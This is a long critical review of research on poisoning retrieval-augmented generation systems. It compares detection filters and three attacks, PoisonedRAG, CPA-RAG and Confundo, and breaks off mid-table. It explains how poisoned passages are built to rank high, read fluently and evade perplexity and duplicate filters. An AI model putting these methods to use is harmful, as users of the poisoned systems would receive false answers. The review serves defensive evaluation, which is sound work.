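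Deleting the question from poisoned passages affected RAGuard more than any other filter except a simple check for the exact question. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, scores the perplexity of a passage's two halves and the passage's similarity to the question. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. A question followed by a statement probably gives the two halves different perplexities, and a copy of the question makes the similarity unusually high, so deleting the question weakens both signals.

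Changing RAGuard's threshold would not have restored its performance. When Kumar and Sahaym allowed every filter a 5% false positive rate, RAGuard missed 21.6% of the passages that contained the question and 79.6% of those that did not.

| Filter | Missed with the question | Missed without it | False positives, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question match | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |
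| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| Near-duplicates | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% / 0.9% |
| DRS (outlying vectors) | 85.4% | 93.0% | 15.4% / 16.4% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |

The near-duplicate filter also lost most of its effectiveness, presumably because the shared question had made the five passages for each target look alike. RAGDefender and the first stage of TrustRAG, which both look for groups of similar retrieved passages, lost much less.

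The experiment is well controlled because the two runs differ by a single edit, and Kumar and Sahaym did not write the passages themselves. However, they tested only 40 questions on a small store and had to rebuild several of the filters, including RAGuard. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The 93% figure in particular would probably be lower in a larger store, where more clean passages compete for each place. There is a sign of this in the same preprint, in a test with a different retriever and only five places in the context. An average of 4.79 of the five poisoned passages ranked in the top five with the question, and 2.40 without it. Zou and colleagues had likewise found that about half of their passages were retrieved from the full NQ store without the added question. Removing the question therefore reduces the number of poisoned passages retrieved, but one or two in the context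 are often enough for the attack to succeed.

### Why the same perplexity filter missed 100% and 6%

The GPT-2 perplexity filter missed every poisoned NQ passage in both runs, so the added question cannot explain why it missed only 6% of the poisoned passages in the collection of medical abstracts.

Kumar and Sahaym attribute the gap to how the passages were written and to the collections they were added to. GPT-4 wrote the NQ passages, so they were fluent. A program produced the medical passages by filling in fixed templates, and these were much harder for GPT-2 to predict than ordinary medical prose.

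The templates explain only part of the difference. The researchers also used templates for financial and legal poison, and the filter missed all of the financial poison and 55% of the legal poison. The collection also matters because the operator sets the threshold from its clean text. Medical abstracts are presumably fairly uniform, so a threshold near the top of their range can still be low enough to catch an awkward passage. The financial collection mixes prose with tables of figures, which a language model predicts poorly, so its threshold has to be much higher. Even when Kumar and Sahaym allowed 5% false positives, the filter missed all of the financial poison.

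Results for a different attack also vary by collection. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, perplexity did little better than chance on NQ but had an AUROC of 0.760 on HotpotQA. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) points out that even repetitive text can score as fluent, so a low perplexity score doesn't prove that the writing is natural.

An operator cannot take a perplexity filter's miss rate from a paper. The operator has to measure it on their own documents and on poisoned passages written by a capable language model, because passages built from templates can make the filter look far better than it is.

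### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers a wider range of attacks, 13 in all. Seven are meant to make the system give a false answer, three to make it refuse a particular question, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. The researchers tested them on five question-answering datasets and on two enlarged versions of each, which add texts that support the correct answer.

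The seven defences fell into three groups. Detection-based defences, which try to find and remove poisoned texts, had "negligible impact across most attack types". Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval process worked against attempts to cause refusals but gave little protection against false answers. Defences that combined detection with such changes did best, but they only partly reduced the attacks' success.

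The result does not mean that the detectors found nothing, since one or two missed passages can be enough to produce the false answer.

The May 2025 benchmark does show that detectors can fail even when the attacker makes no special effort to evade them. According to Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the poison in this benchmark included the exact target question. Most of the detection methods apparently did not use this easy cue effectively. Some of the filters in the tables above, including RAGDefender, came out after the benchmark.

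### Traces that rewording leaves

A reworded passage must still meet the retrieval and generation conditions, and a detector could look for signs of either.

The retrieval condition seems to leave only a weak trace in the wording of poisoned passages. After Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from these passages, they still shared many words with it. A simple score based on this overlap had an AUROC of 0.718, but it missed 84% of the poisoned passages at a 5% false positive rate. Clean passages that answer the question also use many of the same words because they are about the same subject.

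The generation condition can create a contradiction, such as the one between 1911 and 1874. A filter can detect the conflict without identifying the correct date, and a common solution is to keep the largest set of passages that agree. If there are five poisoned passages, they may form that set. Kumar and Sahaym's filter of this kind missed 93.5% of the poisoned NQ passages with the question in place and removed 45.8% of the clean passages.

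An attack that uses several passages is easier to detect, because texts that make the same false claim resemble one another even without a shared opening. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of two filters designed to detect groups of similar passages, using sets of five clean and five poisoned passages. TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they opened with the question and 98.0% when they did not. RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%, respectively.

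These removal rates can overstate how useful the filters are. When the system retrieved only five texts and the poisoned passages included the question, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG then left the language model with no text for 84 questions. The filter prevented the false answers but could not supply the correct ones, because the poisoned passages had already displaced the texts that contained them.

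An attacker can avoid this trace by adding only one document, as ToxicRAG and CorruptRAG do. That document has to outweigh any true passages retrieved with it, which is harder when the store often repeats the correct answer. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG still succeeded on half the NQ questions in Zhang and colleagues' enlarged store.

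## What did CPA-RAG show?

Text optimised with gradients ranks well but reads badly, while fluent text written by a language model may rank too low to be retrieved. In *CPA-RAG*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to produce passages that rank high and read naturally. They tested the attack against four defences and describe its passages as "statistically indistinguishable from benign content". Their data support the narrower claim that the passages get past a perplexity threshold and that a duplicate filter has little effect on them.

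### Design

CPA-RAG keeps the retrieval and generation conditions from *PoisonedRAG* and adds a third, concealment, which requires that the passage not stand out to a filter or a human reader. The attacker knows the target question, chooses the false answer and adds five passages per question.

In the first stage, several commercial language models write candidate passages from differently worded instructions. The attacker keeps a candidate only if a model that reads it gives the false answer and leaves out the true one. In the clock museum example, the reply would have to contain 1874 and not 1911. Using several models and instructions is meant to defeat duplicate filters, since passages that one model writes from one instruction tend to be similar. Perplexity filters should also flag few of the passages, because language models wrote them.

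In the second stage, the models rewrite the surviving candidates to work the target question into the prose, whereas *PoisonedRAG* puts it in front. Three openly available retrievers, standing in for the one the attacker can't see, then score how similar each rewritten passage is to the question. The attacker drops any version that scores too low or no longer produces the false answer. This scoring protects the passage's rank while its wording changes. It should also help against a defence that rewords the user's question before retrieval, because the retrievers compare meanings and not only words.

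The paper is inconsistent about how much access the attacker needs, describing the setting as black-box in the main text but gray-box in the abstract. The pseudocode also labels the model that checks each rewritten passage as the target model. If that model also answers users, the attacker must be able to query it, but doesn't need to query the whole RAG system.

### Success without a filter

Li and colleagues reused the questions and false answers from *PoisonedRAG*, in ten rounds of ten questions for each of the three datasets. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Qwen-Max and four open models with about seven billion parameters each. The abstract gives an average attack success rate of 89% across all models and datasets.

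With GPT-4o answering from five retrieved texts, the results were:

| Dataset | CPA-RAG | PoisonedRAG, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 92% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 86% | 86% |

CPA-RAG was ahead on only one of the three datasets with this model. Across the wider set of models, the paper reports a lead of about five percentage points. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals for the two NQ results are roughly 85–96% and 74–89%, so chance could explain part of the gap. A crude prompt injection built from a fixed template reached 80% on NQ, which suggests that careful writing helps an attacker little when there is no filter to pass.

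CPA-RAG compares more favourably with other natural-looking attacks. One, called Paradox, has a language model turn true facts into false ones, and another adds generated disinformation. They succeeded on only 34–67% of questions, and the system often did not retrieve their passages. With CPA-RAG on NQ, about 95% of the retrieved texts were poisoned.

Like *PoisonedRAG*, *CPA-RAG* counts any answer that contains the target string as a success, which can overstate the success rate when there is only one poisoned passage. The overstatement is probably smaller in *CPA-RAG*'s main tests, which used five poisoned passages. When Dahal and Xiong added five passages per HotpotQA question and used a prompt that only urged caution, a second language model classified 93% of 76 answers as endorsing the false claim. Li and colleagues also told the models to answer briefly, which leaves little room to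 discuss a claim and then reject it.

### What the mix of models adds

Li and colleagues ran simpler versions of the attack to test whether using several models to write the poisoned passages works better than using one. The table gives attack success rates with five retrieved texts, apparently on NQ, with a column for each model that answered the questions.

| Source of the passages | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Qwen-Max | Llama-2-7B |
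|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max only | 51% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o only | 62% | 91% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek only | 58% | 97% | 90% | 93% |
| Varied prompts only | 64% | 87% | 87% | 82% |
| Full attack | 92% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

Using several models to write the passages helped mostly against GPT-4o. Against the other three models, passages from a single writer model did about as well as the full attack. Passages written by GPT-4o alone misled GPT-4o on only 62% of questions, so the gain doesn't come simply from including the answering model among the writers. The paper does not explain the gain further.

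When the system retrieved ten texts, about half of the context was clean. The full attack still succeeded on 81% of questions with GPT-4o, compared with 42–56% for the simpler versions. With the other three models it averaged 82%, no better than any of the simpler versions, and with Llama-2-7B it did worst of all. The paper states that the simpler versions fell below 70% at this setting, but their averages across the four models in its table range from 72% to 79%.

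GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max also helped write the full attack's passages, so the Llama-2-7B result is the best evidence here that the attack works on a model that did not help write them.

The stand-in retrievers also overlapped with the targets, since Contriever and ANCE, two of the three that scored the candidates, were used in the systems under attack. A fairer test used only the third, DPR, to score candidates. With Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, the attack then succeeded 93% of the time against Contriever, 96% against a variant of Contriever trained on MS-MARCO, and 88% against ANCE, compared with 97%, 99% and 94% for the full attack. In this test, an attacker who guessed the wrong retriever would therefore have lost only 3 to 6 points.

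Combining three retrievers may not be necessary, since scoring with ANCE alone did slightly better than the full attack against all three targets. The choice of scoring retriever still matters somewhat. Success against ANCE ranged from 85% when scoring with Contriever to 97% when scoring with ANCE itself, although the paper reports a variation of under 3% between scorers.

Li and colleagues also report a toxicity efficiency score, which divides the attack success rate by the F1 score for retrieval:

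TES = ASR / F1

F1 combines the share of retrieved texts that are poisoned with the share of poisoned texts that the system retrieves. When the attacker adds five passages and the system retrieves five texts, the two shares are equal, so F1 equals both. When the system retrieved ten texts, CPA-RAG's efficiency score was 16–26% higher than black-box PoisonedRAG's, which the paper interprets as a sign that CPA-RAG's passages are more covert and better at manipulating retrieval.

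The score can't show either of these things. It doesn't measure concealment, and it rises when fewer poisoned passages are retrieved but the attack succeeds just as often. Against ANCE, for example, the full attack got more poisoned passages retrieved and succeeded more often than the version that used only DPR, yet it scored 1.05 and the DPR-only version scored 1.14.

### Four defences

The paper tests a perplexity filter, a duplicate filter, and two changes to retrieval: rewording the user's question and retrieving more texts.

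Perplexity filtering changed CPA-RAG's success rate by at most five percentage points. It reduced white-box PoisonedRAG's success rate to below 10% with every model tested, as that attack's passages often had a perplexity above 100. This is a weak comparison, because white-box PoisonedRAG swaps tokens with little regard for grammar. Black-box PoisonedRAG's passages had an average perplexity of 63, and Kumar and Sahaym's GPT-2 filter missed all of its released NQ passages. CPA-RAG was therefore not the first attack that could evade a perplexity filter.

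Duplicate filtering gives better evidence for CPA-RAG's design. It lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG by 19.2% on average across three models, and that of CPA-RAG by 6.5%. The filter must have looked for more than identical copies, since Zou and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates had no effect on PoisonedRAG. Li and colleagues don't explain how similar two passages had to be to count as duplicates.

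The same filter reduced the retrieval F1 score by 33.5% for PoisonedRAG and 10.4% for CPA-RAG, so it evidently removed some of CPA-RAG's passages too. Attack success fell less than retrieval, presumably because the remaining passages were often enough to produce the false answer.

Rewording the question before retrieval barely affected CPA-RAG, with changes generally within 1%. Rewording weakened earlier attacks more in the tests by Zou and colleagues and in *Confundo*, but those tests used different models and rewordings.

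Retrieving ten texts instead of five weakened the attack, cutting its success rate from 94% to 72% with Qwen-Max and from 92% to 81% with GPT-4o, although the paper's summary describes the rate as consistently high. This defence makes prompts longer and only helps if the store contains enough clean texts on the subject.

According to the abstract, CPA-RAG outperformed the best earlier black-box attacks by 14.5 percentage points against combined defences. This lead is larger than the one without defences, as expected for an attack built to pass these particular filters. The tests did not include a learned detector or a check for whether the passage contains the target question.

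### Does the text look natural?

Li and colleagues compared their passages with ordinary texts and with both versions of PoisonedRAG on eight measures:

| Measure | Natural text | CPA-RAG | PoisonedRAG, black-box | PoisonedRAG, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 49.2 | 43.0 | 63.2 | 487.8 |
| Repetition rate | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Syntactic depth | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
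| Grammar and spelling errors | 1.54 | 0.59 | 3.17 | 6.25 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 48.3 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 11.9 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| Gunning fog index | 13.7 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 17.3 |
| Automated Readability Index | 13.6 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 16.3 |

CPA-RAG's poisoned passages have slightly lower average perplexity than natural text, so a filter that looks for high perplexity can't distinguish the two. The passages also contain fewer language errors than natural text.

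The repetition rate is the share of all pairs of passages whose vectors are nearly the same, for example with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If it describes the five passages for one question, which make ten pairs, then about three of CPA-RAG's pairs are near-duplicates, compared with one or two in natural text. By using several writers, CPA-RAG roughly halved the rate of black-box PoisonedRAG, but its rate was still twice that of natural text. The paper claims that CPA-RAG is less repetitive than PoisonedRAG in general, but the white-box version of PoisonedRAG had a lower rate than CPA-RAG.

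These remaining similarities could help a filter that looks for groups of similar passages. TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender both work this way, but Li and colleagues did not test either filter.

Syntactic depth reflects how much a text uses subordinate clauses. CPA-RAG's passages score less than half as high as natural text, though they come closer than those from either version of PoisonedRAG.

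The last four measures estimate reading difficulty, mostly from the length of words and sentences. Li and colleagues count harder text as an advantage because they argue that complex text hides the attack better. But a filter would look for departures from normal text in either direction. Black-box PoisonedRAG is closer to natural text than CPA-RAG on all four reading-difficulty measures, while CPA-RAG is closer on the other four.

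None of this shows how well a detector would do. The table gives only averages, and two groups of texts can have different averages but still overlap too much for any threshold to be useful. A detector could also combine several weak differences into a useful score. To support the claim that the texts are indistinguishable, the researchers would have had to train a classifier on both groups and find that it did no better than chance.

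### The target question is still there

The paper prints the poisoned passages for three questions, fifteen in all. Thirteen contain the target question word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation. The other two contain the same words with the verb moved. For example, "when did the museum open" becomes "when the museum did open".

The rewriting stage inserts the question to keep the passage's rank. The result often reads oddly, because the question rarely fits the grammar of the statement around it. In one passage, Elton John "wrote the song who wrote the song", followed by the rest of the title. A careful human reader would notice that sentence, even though its perplexity may be normal. The first two passages about where to put a microscope slide are also nearly identical.

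An exact-match rule would have caught most of these passages. Fifteen examples are too few to establish the rate for all CPA-RAG passages, especially since the researchers chose which to print, but they show that CPA-RAG's reported success doesn't depend on removing this cue.

The rule cannot be used at ingestion, and it works only if the user words the question as the attacker did. If a visitor asks "What year did the Varnholt Clock Museum first open?", the rule would not flag a passage written around "When did the Varnholt Clock Museum open?" The system would probably still retrieve that passage, since rewording had little effect on the attack. A looser rule could look for any sentence in the passage that asks much the same thing as the user, but FAQ pages legitimately contain such sentences.

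Length may be another clue, since all fifteen passages have fewer than 50 words, while many stores of Wikipedia text split it into chunks of about 100. But a short passage isn't suspicious by itself, and an attacker could easily add harmless text to it.

### The test on a commercial platform

Li and colleagues also tried the attack on BaiLian, an Alibaba platform on which customers can build RAG systems. The document store had 9,175 entries, and the researchers added five poisoned passages per NQ question. BaiLian used an embedding model that was not used to write the passages, a reranker, and Qwen3 to generate the answers. Qwen3 belongs to the same family as Qwen-Max, one of the models used to write the passages, although the paper calls it entirely different from those models.

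The abstract gives success rates of 91–97% for simulations on commercial platforms. The account of the BaiLian test includes only screenshots of examples, with no success rate or number of questions, so a reader can't tell how the researchers arrived at the range.

In CPA-RAG's main example, a user asks where Aeneas went when he left Carthage. The correct answer in the dataset is Italy, but after the poisoning the system gives the attacker's answer, Rome. This is a mild error, since Rome is in Italy and legend makes Aeneas an ancestor of its founders. In a second example, the same attack works with web search switched on.

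These examples show that CPA-RAG can, at least sometimes, get past a commercial reranker and an unfamiliar embedding model, but they are little evidence of how often it would work in a large store. The NQ store in Zou and colleagues' experiments had almost 300 times as many texts, so each poisoned passage would face more competition there. The researchers also put the passages into the store themselves, so the test doesn't show whether an outsider could have done so. According to the abstract, they told the affected model vendors about their findings.

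The cost would not deter many attackers. Li and colleagues put the total for all their experiments at about $140.

### Where the attack fails

Li and colleagues give three likely reasons for failed attacks. One is that clean texts in the context can lead the model back to the correct answer, especially when they outnumber the poisoned ones or rank above them. This fits the lower success rates with ten retrieved texts.

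A model may resist the attack because it learned the correct answer in training. CPA-RAG suggests this explanation for GPT-4o, which may have seen NQ or similar text. When the system retrieved a single text, which was almost always poisoned, GPT-4o gave the false answer for 77% of questions and DeepSeek for 96%. The paper doesn't report a direct test, such as asking each model the questions without retrieved text and checking whether the attack fails more often on those it answers correctly. If the explanation is correct, benchmark results will understate the danger for facts that a model can't have memorised, such as a company's internal prices or the opening year of an obscure museum.

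The third reason is that a poisoned passage sometimes contains the true answer. One passage about the song names Bob Dylan, who wrote it, to deny that he did. Such text can get through because the attack checks what a model answers after reading the passage, but doesn't check the passage itself for the true answer. Another model may then take the name as a hint. Li and colleagues plan to exclude the correct answer in future versions of the attack.

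### No independent re-test has come to light

Several later papers mention CPA-RAG, but none reruns it. The review by Mu and colleagues lists it as an attack with high success rates, repeating the original claim. Lu and colleagues cite it as related work but compare ToxicRAG with PoisonedRAG, two versions of CorruptRAG, and AuthChain, an attack that invents a chain of evidence. *Confundo* uses PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, Joint-GCG and PR-Attack, another optimised attack, for its comparisons on false answers.

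The original PoisonedRAG paper reported 97% attack success on NQ. Lu and colleagues measured 30–46% across four small models when they allowed the attack's black-box version only one passage per question. This gap between set-ups is much larger than CPA-RAG's nine-point lead on NQ, so CPA-RAG's 92% may not carry over to another system either, and a re-test would be useful.

Chunking could change the result. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the target question remains in its best chunk. With the smallest chunks tested, PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and Paradox each kept a median of about a third. That experiment did not include CPA-RAG, whose passages are short enough to fit in a typical chunk if each is its own document. But a system could split a passage that the attacker placed inside a longer page, a case Li and colleagues did not test.

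## What did Confundo show?

Earlier attacks, including CPA-RAG, have reported success rates of around 90%. Most of these figures come from tests in which each poisoned passage is stored whole and the user asks exactly the question the attacker expected. *Confundo*, a February 2026 paper from universities in Hong Kong and Nanjing, argues that such tests overstate the danger, because real systems split documents and real users word questions in their own way. An operator who tries one of these attacks on a system may see it fail and wrongly conclude that the system is safe. The paper presents an attack trained to work under both conditions and to write fluent text.

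### Split documents

An attacker often has to put the false claim inside a longer page without knowing where the system will cut it into chunks. Suppose the page contains the sentence "The Varnholt Clock Museum opened in 1874", and a chunk ends after "opened". That chunk is about the museum's opening and may rank high, but it doesn't contain the date. The next chunk has the date but not the museum's name, so the system may not retrieve it, and even if it does, the chunk doesn't show what happened in 1874.

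Longer passages are more likely to be split between chunks. The main tests of Confundo used 128-token chunks. Passages from AuthChain, the strongest of the earlier attacks in those tests, averaged 115 words. At the paper's ratio of 32 words to 40 tokens, that is about 143 tokens, so a typical AuthChain passage didn't fit in one chunk. Confundo's passages averaged 31 words. If chunks don't overlap and a passage of that length sits at a random point in a long page, a boundary falls inside it only about 30% of the time. Some of Confundo's resistance to splitting therefore comes from its passages being short. Its success rate fell slightly with larger chunks, where a short passage makes up less of the text.

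*When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, by a different group, found that attack success fell steeply when the system both split documents and used a reranker. The table gives attack success rates on NQ with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

The pattern was the same on three datasets and with six language models. CRCP, the paper's own attack, optimises passages to remain effective across different chunk boundaries and to score highly with a reranker. The researchers did not test Confundo.

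These results don't separate the effect of chunking from that of reranking. The reranker probably accounts for much of the loss, since CRCP's success fell to 56% when the researchers left the reranker out of its optimisation. The chunks may also have been unusually small. The paper gives their sizes in characters, and if that unit is right, they held only about 20 to 85 words.

Some systems run the embedding model over the whole document before splitting it into chunks, so each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text. With the smallest chunks, this lowered CRCP's success rate from 80–86% to 70–77%, presumably because legitimate text on the same page diluted the poisoned text.

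Both papers that measured the sharp drop in older attacks' effectiveness also present a new attack that avoids it, and weak results for the older attacks make the new ones look better. Their explanation for the drop is plausible, but researchers with no attack of their own to promote still need to confirm how large it is.

### Reworded questions

Many earlier attacks build a passage around one wording of the target question. When the researchers paraphrased the Harry Potter questions in their main dataset, success rates fell by 40–50% for the earlier attacks and by 7% for Confundo. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original rate, but Confundo's lead is large either way. For AuthChain, which started at 54%, a 45% loss could mean a fall to 30% or to 9%.

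Rewording weakened *PoisonedRAG*'s black-box attack much less in tests by Zou and colleagues than in Confundo's tests, and it barely affected CPA-RAG. Those experiments added five poisoned passages per question, whereas Confundo's added one. With five, the passages can drop several places in the ranking and some can still reach the context. Rewording is therefore likely to be a stronger defence against an attacker who can plant only one text.

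### Design

Confundo assumes an attacker who cannot inspect or query the target system and can only publish documents that the system will later collect. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small open language model, less than a tenth the size of the main models under attack, to write the poisoned passages. The model writes a passage, a program scores it on five criteria, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely.

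| Reward | What earns it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | words shared with the question, and similar vectors under three embedding models | to rank high in a system whose search method is unknown |
| Influence | a stand-in language model that reads only the passage gives the target answer | to change the answer once the system retrieves the passage |
| Rewording | the passage also does well on retrieval and influence for paraphrased questions | to avoid depending on one wording |
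| Splitting | after a random cut, the better of the two pieces still scores well | to leave a working piece wherever a chunk ends |
| Fluency | low perplexity | to pass a perplexity filter |

A limit on length keeps the passages short, partly because the researchers expect long ones to attract attention.

The splitting reward probably encourages repetition, because a passage that may be cut at any point is more likely to still work if it names both the subject and the false answer more than once. The reward for shared words also favours repeating the question's terms. Both kinds of repetition could make the passages easier to detect, even though neither necessarily raises perplexity.

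Once trained, the generator can write passages for questions it has never seen, so an attacker can reuse it for many targets. A generator trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, reached 83% on its training questions and 74% on new questions from that set. One trained on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on the same new questions. The main results below, however, are for questions the generator was trained on, which is realistic when the attacker has a fixed list of targets.

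### Success rates

The target system retrieved three chunks for each question, and the attacker added one poisoned passage. When Llama3-8b answered Harry Potter questions, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain.

The attack also worked on components not used in its training. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across the language models tested, including DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 22 percentage points above the other attacks. Systems retrieved nearly all of its passages even when they used an embedding model left out of training, keyword search, or a mix of methods. Training against several retrievers helped, because a generator trained with only one embedding model did well mainly against systems that used the same model. For CPA-RAG, by contrast, a single well-chosen scoring retriever had worked about as well as three.

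Allowing only one passage per question puts some of the older attacks at a disadvantage. *PoisonedRAG*'s attack normally uses five and was much weaker with one in the tests by Lu and colleagues. Confundo's lead over that attack is therefore due partly to better writing and partly to a setting that suits Confundo. The paper also doesn't give the number of questions in these tests, so readers can't work out how much of a difference might be due to chance.

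During training, *Confundo* counts an answer as a success if it contains the target answer anywhere, which it describes as the convention in earlier work. Under this criterion, an answer that only mentions the target can count the same as one that endorses it, so training does not reward the generator for producing endorsements rather than mentions. Dahal and Xiong found that the choice of criterion can even change how defences rank. *Confundo* notes that a language model could judge the answers instead, but reports no such check.

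#### Biased and irrelevant answers

Confundo can also be trained to cause other kinds of harm by changing its reward for influence. The researchers trained it to elicit negative answers to questions from ProCon, a website that presents arguments for and against controversial proposals. The share of negative answers from Qwen3-8b rose from 6% to 60%. With two other attacks designed for this purpose, the share was at most 10%.

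A different sentiment classifier from the one used in training identified the negative answers, so the generator can't have succeeded merely by exploiting one classifier's quirks. But tone is an imperfect measure of opinion. An answer that supports a ban on a dangerous product may still sound very negative.

Confundo can also make a system hallucinate. On RAGTruth, a collection for studying unsupported claims in RAG answers, the hallucination rate rose from 6% to 98% with Qwen3-8b and from 2% to 95% with Llama3-8b. An answer counted if it omitted the correct answer and an automatic detector judged it to be hallucinated. In the paper's printed example, a user who asks how to fold a quilt gets an irrelevant reply, which a user is much more likely to notice than a wrong date. Confundo outperformed the two other attacks tested here, but its lead means little because they rely on prompt injection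 and were not designed to poison a document store.

### Reranking and paraphrasing

The researchers tried two kinds of defence that change what the language model reads. The rates are for Harry Potter questions, apparently all with Llama3-8b.

| Defence | Confundo's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Reranking | 78% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 81% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved chunks | 76% |
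| Paraphrasing both | 73% |

AuthChain reached 55% with the reranker, almost the same as without it. The paper attributes this to chunk order having little effect on the answer, which suggests that the reranker only reordered chunks the system had already chosen. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, the reranker selected the final chunks from a longer list and could exclude the poison. That setup is harder to attack, and Confundo's 78% doesn't show that it would succeed there.

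Paraphrasing does little to weaken a false claim that remains clear in other words. A faithful paraphrase of "the museum opened in 1874" still gives 1874. But paraphrasing can break up wording that happens to influence a model strongly, which may explain why rewriting the chunks helped more than rewriting the question. With Qwen3-8b, a model from the same family as Confundo's generator, even paraphrasing both the chunks and the question lowered the attack's success rate only from 88% to 83%.

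### What fluency adds to the attack

To see what each part of the training contributes, the researchers left out one part at a time.

| Version | Poison retrieved | Success, Qwen3-8b | Success, Llama3-8b | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Confundo | 100% | 88% | 88% | 13.1 |
| Without the fluency reward | 93% | 77% | 72% | 64.1 |
| Without training for the pipeline | 91% | 62% | 59% | 20.7 |
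| Without the retrieval reward | 66% | 53% | 61% | 46.1 |
| Without the influence reward | 5% | 9% | 6% | 8.7 |

Leaving out the fluency reward raised perplexity nearly fivefold and lowered success with Llama3-8b by 16 percentage points. No filter was running, so the reward made the attack more effective as well as harder to detect. Retrieval fell by only seven points, so most of the loss came from the language model, perhaps because it is less likely to follow awkward text. Because Confundo writes its passages from scratch, a fluency requirement does not seem to weaken it as it does attacks that edit existing texts.

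Training for the pipeline, which apparently means the rewards for rewording and splitting together, contributed even more. Without it, the system still retrieved poison for 91% of questions, but Llama3-8b gave the target answer for only 59%. A likely reason is that some retrieved chunks contained part of the passage but not the false answer, like the museum chunk that ended before the date.

The other two rows show that the parts of the training affect one another. Without the retrieval reward, perplexity rose to 46.1, although that reward doesn't measure fluency. Without the influence reward, the retrieval rate fell to 5%, although training still rewarded retrieval. The generator may have started producing predictable text that had little to do with the question. If so, that row shows only that this training run failed. In the same row, the success rate with Qwen3-8b was higher than the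 retrieval rate, so the system gave the target answer to at least 4% of questions without any help from the poison.

Differences between training runs could also account for part of the fluency effect. The rise in perplexity from 13.1 to 64.1 is probably too large to be chance, but chance is a more plausible explanation for the 16-point fall in success.

### Does the text evade detection?

The paper gives only perplexity values as evidence that Confundo's passages pass a perplexity filter. It reports no threshold, miss rate, false-positive rate or AUROC. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, which presents another attack, criticises earlier attacks and reports that a simple perplexity filter can reach an AUROC of at least 0.9 against them. An AUROC for Confundo's passages would show how well a perplexity filter can distinguish them from clean text.

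A filter that flags only high perplexity would probably miss *Confundo*'s poisoned passages, because their perplexity averages 13.1, compared with 23.4 for the Harry Potter collection. A filter that also flags unusually low perplexity might catch some. Its usefulness would depend on how much perplexity varies among clean texts, which *Confundo* doesn't report. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, that variation made perplexity nearly useless for detection on NQ.

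Confundo also makes detection harder by hiding its text in a longer page, so a filter is likely to score a chunk that is mostly ordinary text. If 38 tokens of poisoned text with a perplexity of 13.1 share a chunk with 90 tokens of ordinary text at 23.4, averaging the logarithms gives about 20 for the whole chunk, which is close to normal. Even if the poisoned text had a perplexity of 64.1, as in the version without the fluency reward, the chunk would score only a little over 30. The estimate is rough, since a model's predictions also depend on the surrounding text, but it suggests that a filter should score shorter stretches as well as whole chunks. This could increase false alarms, because scores vary more across shorter stretches of clean text.

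The paper includes one of Confundo's passages, written to make a system answer that the Slytherin team has the ball in a match. The passage has 20 words in three sentences. Each sentence gives the answer, and one explicitly labels it as the answer. The first sentence lacks a verb, and the last has a stray article. A human editor would find the passage odd, but its perplexity is 25.0, lower than that of the four other attacks' passages for the same question, which range from 33.1 to 94.8.

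A rule that searches for the exact target question would miss this passage, which rearranges the question's words into statements, but nearly all the passages printed in CPA-RAG contain the question. Rules that look for repeated statements or for phrases that announce an answer might catch the Confundo passage, though both rules would also flag quizzes and FAQ pages. One example can't show how common these features are in Confundo's output, but the Confundo paper observes that most of the attacks it compares, including its own, tend to repeat the question's content together with the answer.

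The evaluation did not include a duplicate check, a learned detector or a search for contradictions between chunks. The missing duplicate check matters less than the other two, because it would have little to find with only one passage per question. All of Confundo's passages come from one trained generator, so their wording may contain patterns that a classifier could learn. The paper's conclusion that existing defences are insufficient therefore goes well beyond the few it tested.

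Confundo also proposes that website owners add its text to their own pages to spoil the answers of RAG systems that copy the pages without permission. In a test on a page about an invented academic, styling hid the added text from people, and the system then correctly answered only 2 of 40 questions it had previously got right. This use is easier to stop than the main attack, because storing only a page's visible text would remove the hidden poison, whether a site owner or an attacker had added it.

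### Lower rates in a later test

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, tested their own defence against what they call Confundo-style poisoning and also measured how often the attack succeeded with no defence. For each of 50 questions per dataset, they placed one poisoned document among the ten retrieved documents, so the attack could not fail at the retrieval stage. DeepSeek-Chat wrote the answers.

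| Dataset | Subject | Success with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | scientific claims | 62.0% |
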